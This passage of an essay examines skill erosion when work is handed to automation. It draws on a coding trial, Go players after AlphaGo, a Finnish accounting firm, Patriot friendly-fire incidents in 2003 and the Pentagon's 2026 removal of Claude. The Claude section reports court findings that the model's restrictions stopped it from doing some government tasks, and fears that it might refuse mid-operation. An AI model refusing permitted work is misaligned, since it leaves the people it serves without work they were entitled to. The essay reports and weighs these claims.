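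The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them by themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The section chiefs at Fort Polk needed a similar skill to catch the AI's mistakes. An officer who has never had to fix an unworkable timetable may not recognise one.

The trial shows skill never acquired, where a newcomer does not develop an ability because a machine does the work that would have taught it. None of these programmers could use Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. The students in the flight-planning experiments had learned to use a slide rule before they were given tablets, so their decline was skill decay. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "deskilling" and "never-skilling" in *AI as Teammate*, a theoretical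 paper on medical training. They add "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that passes for a sound one. An example would be a lieutenant who learned march timings from an AI that was regularly half an hour out.

Officers who have lost the ability to plan without AI need different tests and training from those who never acquired it. If an officer's skill has decayed, retaking a test he took before the AI arrived will reveal the loss. An officer who never acquired the skill has no earlier score, so he can only be compared with people who learned without AI, and after some years a headquarters may have none left. He also needs more than a refresher exercise, because he has to be taught from the start by somebody who can still plan without AI.

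Experienced people can also fail to learn new skills when they work with AI. More than half of the programmers in the trial had at least seven years of coding experience, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. A veteran planner is also a beginner in an unfamiliar theatre or with a new type of weapon, and if AI does the planning, he could finish a posting without learning how either changes a plan.

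How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI repeatedly check and fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
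| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then questioned it to understand the result | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The seven programmers who asked the AI only to explain the tool's concepts, and did the work themselves, scored about as well as those without AI. They took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The people who did worst stayed busy, sending the AI between five and fifteen queries, but relied on it to solve each problem as it came up. A staff officer who spends the day prompting an AI to correct its plan may also feel fully involved and learn very little.

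These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last or close after a few weeks on the job. But the trial may also understate the problem, because the assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an old model by now, and its users still had to think about what to ask. Anthropic expects larger effects from agents that do the whole job, and these are closer to what the Pentagon is building with Agent Network.

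The pilot studies showed that it can be hard to get people to practise unaided. In the first, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about a quarter still did.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and within two years anyone could download a program that played better than any human.

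Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program called KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision. By this measure, professional play improved little over the first 66 years, then improved markedly after the new programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

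The players also became more original. After 2016, the first move to create a sequence nobody had played before came earlier in the game. Before AI, such novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which closed most of the gap.

Go differs from the colonoscopy and programming cases because the program never plays for the professional. Consulting one during a match is cheating. Players can study positions with the program beforehand and use it afterwards to see where the game turned, but during the match they must find every move alone, against an opponent who punishes mistakes. Each match therefore works like a reversion drill, an exercise in which people do without a system they normally rely on. If professionals had been allowed to play the machine's moves, the standard of play would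 have risen faster and further, but the players would not have needed to learn anything.

What the program showed players also seems to have mattered. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. At first players could learn only from the moves in AlphaGo's games, and their decisions did not improve meaningfully. Their decisions improved only after October 2017, when open-source programs such as Leela Zero let them try a different move, see how the program would answer it, and watch the estimated chance of winning change. The timing doesn't prove that the explanations caused the improvement, because players had also had longer to digest AlphaGo's ideas and could now practise at home against a superhuman opponent. But it fits with the programming trial, where people who asked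 why did better than those who took the answer. A staff could learn more from an AI that shows what happens if the enemy takes the upstream ford than from one that only recommends where to put the reserve.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the players had merely memorised the machine's openings. The improvement remained when they excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, which were about 40 percent of all human moves. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the machine's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help, also improved. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that no one had played before, yet decisions between moves 21 and 50 were better too.

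This rules out rote copying of whole openings as the full explanation, but the players may still have relied partly on memory. A position can be new as a whole but contain a familiar pattern in one corner, and a player who has memorised the machine's answer to that pattern will do well there. Moves that differ from KataGo's first choice may still be ones the player has seen a program recommend. The study also covers only the first 60 moves, because learning from AI seemed to be concentrated there, while professional games in the Korean data last 216 moves on average. So the players probably got better at judging early positions, but there is less reason to think they improved at the long tactical fights that follow.

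### Practice, feedback and effort

The clearest difference between the Go professionals and the programmers who delegated is that the professionals did the whole task unaided in every match, while the programmers never did. But unaided practice may not be enough. If AI did cause the decline in Poland, it did so among doctors who still worked without it about half the time.

Endoscopists, like the students who kept using the slide rule, often don't find out what they got wrong. A doctor who overlooks a growth sees nothing unusual, and the growth may take years to become cancer, if it ever does. A Go player finds out within hours who won and can use a program to see why. The programmers working alone learned of mistakes when their code failed to run. A headquarters that plans by hand once a month and files the result, like the endoscopist, often won't find out what it got wrong. Besides war-gaming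 the plan, its staff could compare it with the AI's version and argue over the differences, much as a Go player reviews a match with a program.

Some evidence also suggests that people should attempt the problem before they see the AI's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. This supports parallel planning, in which people plan the same problem as the AI without first seeing its answer. However, none of the studies here tested the order directly, and the two programmers with the highest scores saw the AI's code first and worked to understand it afterwards. Thinking hard after seeing the AI's answer may work as well, if people actually do it, but asking them for a plan first at least makes it obvious when they haven't thought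 hard about the problem.

A staff can't copy the Go players completely. Go programs are so much stronger than any human that players can treat their evaluation of a move as close to the truth, but a staff has no comparably reliable source. Officers who study an AI's plans may learn its mistakes along with its insights. Go professionals also have a strong incentive to learn because they will face their next opponent alone. An officer who is working to a deadline and expects to have the AI tomorrow has little such incentive, so leaving practice to individual initiative would probably fail. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and record performance with and without it separately. In a headquarters, performance without the AI would directly measure the staff's fallback planning capacity.

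## An accounting firm that switched off its software

Researchers could see what the endoscopists and Go players could do alone, because the endoscopists still examined patients without AI and the Go players still played their own matches. At a Finnish accounting firm, a whole office left one of its tasks to software for years. When managers replaced the software, the office could not go back to doing the task by hand.

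*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added later interviews and a theory of what went wrong. The researchers call the firm AccComp and give its employees false names. They found the problem by accident in November 2016, while interviewing thirteen employees about automation in general. Three experienced accountants mentioned struggling with work a program used to do. The researchers then interviewed the program's vendor and an official of the national accountants' association, and returned to the people most affected in 2017 and 2020. In all, they held 25 interviews with 16 people.

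### What the software did

The task was to track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Suppose it writes off €10,000 this year under its own accounting plan but €25,000 for tax. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. If nobody does, the differences pile up and become very hard to trace. Finnish law on this changes often and the tax office gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

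From 2008, AccComp used a program to calculate depreciation. An accountant typed in an asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the amounts, recorded the differences and filled in a report that looked just like the tax form. It also drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, according to an article in Stuff, a South African technology site.

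AccComp had taken some precautions. The program could show how it had reached a figure, and the vendor ran courses. The firm appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended the courses and taught the others. But the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Amy, one of those responsible for fixed assets, often stopped listening during the internal training, because the program would take care of any change in the law. Her colleague Mary pasted its suggested answers into her replies to the tax office, although she and Amy were both legally responsible for what they sent.

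### The entries nobody made

In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced the program and the main accounting system with a single system for the whole company. They wanted fewer systems and had no complaint about the program. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

Before the switch, the accountants told the managers which features they wanted to keep, but could not list them all because they did not know everything the program did. The project left out one feature as a luxury, and it turned out to be the one that recorded the depreciation differences. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

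Nobody recorded the differences after that. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. According to the 2018 paper, two years of entries were missing, though one accountant in it remembers noticing the problem after about a year. A client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the vendor whose program it had dropped, and they reconstructed the missing amounts.

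Sue, one of the accountants, had managed fixed assets by hand before 2008 and had forgotten much of it, which is skill decay. Amy had never done the work without the program, so she had never acquired the skill. John, their team leader, knew the subject well when he introduced the program, but came to trust it so completely that he stopped questioning its reports.

To recover, the accountants opened old client records in an offline copy of the program and worked backwards from its figures. They read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments. AccComp held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. Sue, who had mostly done general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues saw a clear improvement, though not a full recovery.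 The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, but this time it expected the accountants to understand what the system was doing.

### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the case by adapting a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens a slower, more lasting one. The burden at AccComp was a tedious and difficult task. Accountants could lighten it by getting better at the work, which takes years, or by handing it to the program, which helped at once.

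The program hardly ever failed, so the accountants no longer followed the steps of the calculation, kept up with the law or checked the finished reports. As a result, they forgot what they had known and learned little that was new. Doing the task by hand would now have been harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.

Management went through a similar loop. The program saved time and let the same staff get more done, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. They required only the key user to attend outside courses and never tested the others. Without that pressure, the accountants paid even less attention.

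Good results hid all of this. Before 2008, the tax office routinely asked questions that showed accountants where a report was wrong or unclear. The program's reports were so clean that the questions nearly stopped. A manager who watched the error rate would have seen an improvement while the office was losing its ability to work without the program. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, warns that firms "may preserve throughput while losing recovery capacity". Even the program's explanations seem to have added to the problem, because the accountants were reassured that they could look things up and so felt no need to. Officers will likewise learn little from an AI planner's explanations, such as why it put the reserve at the road junction, if they never ask for them.

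The last link in the loop, from lost skill to greater reliance, has the least evidence. The program did nearly everything from the start, so the accountants had little room to rely on it more. The best sign of this link is that they pleaded for the automation to come back after the switch. Managers refused, arguing that the accountants ought to have the skill themselves.

Two mathematical models show how such a loop could behave. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put a person's skill on a scale from 0 to 1. The person gives a share *p* of tasks to an AI and does the rest. Practice raises skill and delegation lowers it, with a number *Δ* setting how strongly delegation pulls it down. If *p* never changes, skill settles at

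(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *Δp*).

With *Δ* at 2, the paper's default, the skill of someone who delegates a tenth of the work falls to 0.82 and stays there, while the skill of someone who delegates half settles at 0.33. If people instead delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. The outcome depends on their initial skill and reliance, and a better AI leaves more of them unskilled. These numbers don't come from a real workforce. Still, the result is a reason to set by rule how much planning a staff does by hand, because a staff that delegates based on whether it or the AI currently plans better will keep handing over more.

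*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models when people who rely on AI return to working without it. In the model, workers tend to copy colleagues who are doing well, and an expert's unaided work is worth 1. A group of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, they return to independent work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, this threshold rises to 0.49. How fast they forget does not affect it.

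AccComp's accountants had no such choice, and neither does a brigade whose link is jammed. The model fits better when a commander loses trust in an AI that still runs. Poisoned data might make the AI's plans much worse than those the staff used to write, but still better than any the staff can write now. The commander would then have to choose between bad plans from the AI and bad plans from the staff.

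### What an office can lose

A skills test can cover only the tasks its writer knows about. Volz could measure how well each student worked out a heading because she knew that a flight plan needs one. At AccComp, the accountants no longer thought of recording the depreciation differences as part of their job, and only the program still did it. A test of each accountant would have missed the gap unless whoever wrote it remembered that step.

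The same could happen at the river crossing. The AI might always route fuel trucks away from the road the reserve needs, but never list this as a separate task. Officers who take over might then write a sound counterattack order in one section and a sound supply plan in another, and discover the traffic jam only when the reserve moves.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) examines what remains after organisations withdraw AI systems. It suggests asking separately whether staff could do the old task competently today without the system, and whether the way they work still assumes that the system's output exists. A headquarters could ask both questions while its AI is running, although answering the second requires someone to trace where each part of the plan came from. Frimpong cites the 2018 paper on AccComp for the loss of skill, so *AI Debris* provides a useful checklist but not a second case.

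Having someone who can check the work is not enough either. Carol, who ran AccComp's accounting centre, was highly proficient in fixed assets. She discovered how little the accountants knew when she asked where some numbers in a tax report came from and one of them said the program. She had been at the firm for about two years before the switch and could have asked earlier, but the reports were correct, so she had no reason to.

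This evidence comes from one firm and relies on people's memories. Only four of those interviewed had experienced the loss themselves, and some were recalling events from more than a decade earlier. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the years with the program. The later paper reports that AccComp used the program for seven years, while the earlier one reports more than ten. The missing entries also have a simpler possible explanation. A company that replaces a program without listing its functions may drop one by mistake, however skilled its staff are. But the accountants did not notice the problem for a long time and then needed outside help to fix it, which suggests a loss of skill.

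Rinta-Kahila and colleagues showed their loops to four people at two other accounting firms, who found them convincing. That makes the loops plausible but does not test them.

AccComp may have been right to use the program. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers it highly beneficial and thinks his team was caught out by complacency. Seven years of correct reports may have justified two difficult years. A brigade can't spread its losses over a decade in this way, because it could lose the river in a single bad week.

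### When officers move on

AccComp's staff were unusually stable by military standards. When the firm switched off the software, Sue had been there for well over a decade, and she and John had both managed fixed assets by hand. Officers commonly change posts every two or three years, so over seven years a headquarters would replace nearly all of its staff at least twice. Nobody still there would remember how it planned before the AI arrived, or why it did things in a particular order. AccComp's key user left because he or she was unhappy, but a headquarters would lose its key user on a date fixed in advance.

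Moving people between units also helps, because a new arrival may come from a unit that still plans by hand. But if every headquarters adopts the same platform, newcomers will have the same gaps as the people they replace. Armies write more down than AccComp did, and an officer who has forgotten the seven steps can look them up. But the accountants could look up the tax law too, and they still needed about two years, even with old records to study and consultants to call. A staff cut off by jamming could not call consultants.

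*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models why an employer might let this happen. The firm in the model has an AI that does better work than its employees but sometimes fails. Giving employees more of the work lowers output now but builds the skills they will need when the AI next fails. If employees can leave and choose jobs with little regard for how much they would learn, the firm invests less in their skills than it would if they had to stay, because another employer may get the benefit.

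A commander whose planners leave in two years has a similar reason to neglect hand planning. Planning by hand slows this year's exercises, and much of the benefit goes to whichever headquarters the officers join next. The army as a whole keeps most of those officers, so it has more reason than any one commander to require hand planning and to check that it happens.

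## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

An army that requires its people to practise must also decide what they practise. Before it invaded Iraq in March 2003, the US Army had trained and certified its Patriot air-defence missile crews, who had the authority to stop a launch. Within two weeks of the invasion, Patriot missiles had destroyed a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

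### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. When the radar picks up an object, a computer classifies it by its flight path and other features. Through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery also sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew see a symbol for the type of object, combine it with what they know from other sources, and apply the rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire.

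The battery needs an operator's authorisation to launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where objects are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched to it. The apparent success convinced the Army that it could rely on this mode, and it then cut training and put less experienced people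 in the crews.

In 2003 Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, although they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions through the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

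### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They checked for an IFF reply, got none and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the event, but the British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

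The crew knew very little about what else was in the air. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on weapons from all over the world, and it was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it.

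The British board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the US Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

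The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot, who according to the Defense Science Board mistook the battery for an enemy one, fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. It is unclear how the battery's computer had classified the F-16, or how long the crew had to react. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to intervene, but the claim needs better support. There were apparently more near misses than the official count. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on other allied pilots who had to manoeuvre hard and call for help to shake off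 a Patriot radar.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone readied the launchers. On 2 April, as two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq, a Patriot missile hit one of them and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

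There are two accounts of how this happened. In Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two launches.

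In Hawley's version, radar interference produced a track of a nonexistent ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. In both accounts, people at several posts accepted a nonexistent threat as real. Neither account gives the time they had to decide.

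The Air Force, which had authority over Patriot launches, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

### Control on paper

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory what had gone wrong and how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had described the danger in a 1992 paper. An officer from the Army's investigation read it after the war and said it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley's diagnosis was therefore more than hindsight, though the earlier paper also gave him a stake in being right.

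He concluded that the Army had taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up their equipment, through fixed drills. Crews who performed the drills correctly counted as ready for combat. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, distinguish operating a machine from using it to achieve something. A drilled crew could operate the machine, and could fight a battle in which everything was what it appeared to be. Air-defence soldiers told them that the basic crew certificate amounted to a learner's permit. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

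For about twenty years, US policy had required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it. In practice, Hawley writes, developers and commanders were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Before operators can use their authority to overrule the computer, they must notice that something is wrong and work out what it is, within a minute, after hours of watching. This is an extreme case of the out-of-the-loop problem, and it was worse for these crews because many of them had probably never learned to judge an air battle and so had nothing to fall back on when the drill did not fit.

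### What better crews would cost

Hawley's team recommended much deeper training and changes to the controls that would give operators a real decision to make. Crews would first master ordinary battles and then face confusing ones with surprises. Instructors would have done the job recently and would correct mistakes at once. They would also need a steady supply of new scenarios, because trainees recognise a scenario after about three runs and start to game it.

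Hawley and Mares cite a rule of thumb that a novice in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert, counting both school and on-the-job training. The American battalion whose programme they examined expected soldiers to pass the basic crew certificate within 180 days of arriving and the highest one within 270. In Israel, an officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to qualify fully to control a Patriot battery's fire. American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months. These comparisons show that other organisations accept longer training, but not that Israeli crews make fewer mistakes. The 5,000-hour figure does not come from Patriot crews.

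The Army adopted the cheaper recommendations from Hawley's team. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the standby workaround and requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Units could also get separate training simulators. But the Army did not rebuild its training around practice with expert feedback, which Hawley's team considered the most important step. It also still reassigned people before they became proficient. The Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot now needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

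Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, had added checks before a launch and was teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. But training had not become much longer, and crews in tests still made errors like those of 2003 when events departed from the script. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that Army researchers developed to introduce less experienced crew members to complex situations. Hawley's 2017 account predates Ukraine's use of Patriot, so it doesn't show how crews cope with years of frequent missile attacks.

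### Bad equipment or unprepared crews?

The Defense Science Board put more weight on equipment. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share a reliable common picture, which left a battery "very much alone". With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, a Patriot might observe a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, so even a very rare fault would cause a few disasters, however good the crews were.

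In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces the software's faults back to how the Pentagon bought it. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, won a modernisation contract in 1985 and put off most testing with users until the design was nearly finished. By then it was too expensive to change, so operators had to make up for its faults. Hawley makes the same complaint about military purchasing.

The equipment explanation is stronger for the Tornado. The British board found that a working transponder would have prevented the engagement, and listed crew training as only one of many contributing factors, along with the rules of engagement and flight route planning. A more expert crew would still have had one minute to decide, no IFF reply and no wider picture of the airspace. But they might have known enough about Iraq's weapons to doubt the symbol and wait, which would probably have saved the aircraft.

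The loss of the F/A-18 is harder to blame on missing communication links. According to Central Command, the two batteries and the command centre were in contact, which made things worse because each treated the others' mistake as confirmation. According to Hawley, interference created the false track, but an officer caused the launch because he did not know, or forgot, what his order would do in automatic mode. Better training could have prevented that error.

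The screens were wrong because of bad equipment, and poor training helps explain why nobody questioned them. The Board accepted much of this, since its third finding was that Patriot was too automatic for the conditions in Iraq and that operators had learned to trust it too much. It recommended more human control as well as better IFF.

Nobody has tested expert crews on the same displays, so the effect of better training alone is unknown. A 2006 test of improved software came closest. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors were still far too frequent, but the crews were again poorly trained and the network sometimes failed, so the test can't separate the effect of poor training from other causes.

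Crews could at least have been told how often to expect a mistake. By Hawley's count, American Patriots engaged eleven targets in the war, two of which were friendly aircraft. (Ding includes the F-16 and counts three out of twelve.) Such errors were extremely rare relative to the 41,000 flights, but a crew about to fire needed to know what share of engagements were mistakes, which was close to one in five.

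### From a minute to a day

These crews had to decide whether to veto a machine's decisions, but did not have to do its work themselves. Their experience is therefore better evidence about whether a staff would notice a bad plan from its AI than about whether the staff could write a better one.

A planning staff has far more time than a Patriot crew to notice a mistake. The brigade at the river crossing has 24 hours to plan, and its officers can telephone a scout, measure a road or ask the division for a second opinion. Hawley and Mares argue that experts under time pressure act on familiar patterns and seldom compare options, but a day is long enough for a staff to work through its seven planning steps. Inexperienced planners may therefore be able to rely on procedure in a way that an inexperienced Patriot crew could not.

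A staff, however, has far more to grasp than a Patriot crew, which had to answer one question about one object. Extra hours help only if officers use them to gather evidence that did not come from the AI. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have received new radar data just by waiting, but a staff that spends its day formatting the AI's plan learns nothing about whether the plan will work. Agreement between sections also means little if they all rely on the same AI. In the F/A-18 case, the Patriot batteries confirmed each other's error.

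A commander who can reject an AI's plan has the same kind of authority as the Patriot crews. To test whether that authority is real, trainers could slip a serious flaw into the plan, such as a route over a bridge that the enemy has already destroyed, and see whether anyone objects. The Defense Science Board wanted similar unannounced surprises in Patriot training. Training time is a harder problem. If planners also need about 5,000 hours, an officer who starts as a novice would spend most or all of a two- or three-year posting becoming competent.

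The standby order also illustrates the risk of only partly withdrawing trust in automation during a campaign. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the automation on but blocked its last step. According to Hawley, this improvised arrangement turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. A headquarters that starts to doubt its AI may well do something similar, letting it keep planning but holding its orders until an officer releases them. Its officers would need to know exactly what a release sets in motion, including any movements the AI has scheduled since they last looked, and they should rehearse releasing orders before the campaign.

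## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2003, American commanders curbed the Patriot's automation within days of an accident, while the war went on. In 2026, one day before the United States began striking Iran, the Pentagon ordered its forces to stop using Anthropic's AI model Claude altogether. This is probably the closest any military has publicly come to losing its AI mid-campaign. But the Pentagon allowed six months for the change, and it mostly replaced Claude with other models rather than people.

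### The order and the war

Anthropic won approval to run Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and until early 2026 no other large language model was publicly known to be running there. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed a wider rollout on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

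Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its negotiations, also feared that Claude might refuse a task during a fight. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he traces this fear to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had asked Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic calls the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access to Claude.

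On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Claude was still in use when the strikes on Iran began the next day, and Ma reports that the military was still using it there a week later.

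Sources differ on when the designation took effect. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, but Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* reported that no formal notice had gone out by the afternoon of 3 March. His letter is dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. The Pentagon made it public on 5 March, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (2026). Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that a further document, also dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March. Deutscher's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban* (2026) puts the ban in June, but the court records rule that out. For staffs the more important date was 5 March, when the Pentagon's chief information officer gave them 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems.

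Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the orders but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation under the other law. According to MeriTalk, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The removal could therefore continue during the litigation. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Seventeen former officials asked the full court in October to rehear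 the case (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

The two courts also considered how a supplier's model might stop working, a technical question that matters to any headquarters. The Washington majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Deutscher quotes the majority's finding that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The California judge found that once a model runs on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see how staff use it. The blocked requests that the government's lawyers kept citing in California came from a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version.

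Both courts could be right, since a model can refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. But the military lost Claude because its own government removed the model while it was working, not because the model refused or the company intervened. No technical test of the model could have predicted the removal.

### What staffs did

Most of what is publicly known about daily work during the phase-out comes from a Reuters report in Air Force Times, which relies largely on officials and contractors who spoke anonymously. One official said some staff had gone back to querying large datasets manually, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, instead of having Claude do it. This is the clearest sign of people taking work back, but the work was finding information, not making plans. Software developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and agents they had built to sift data.

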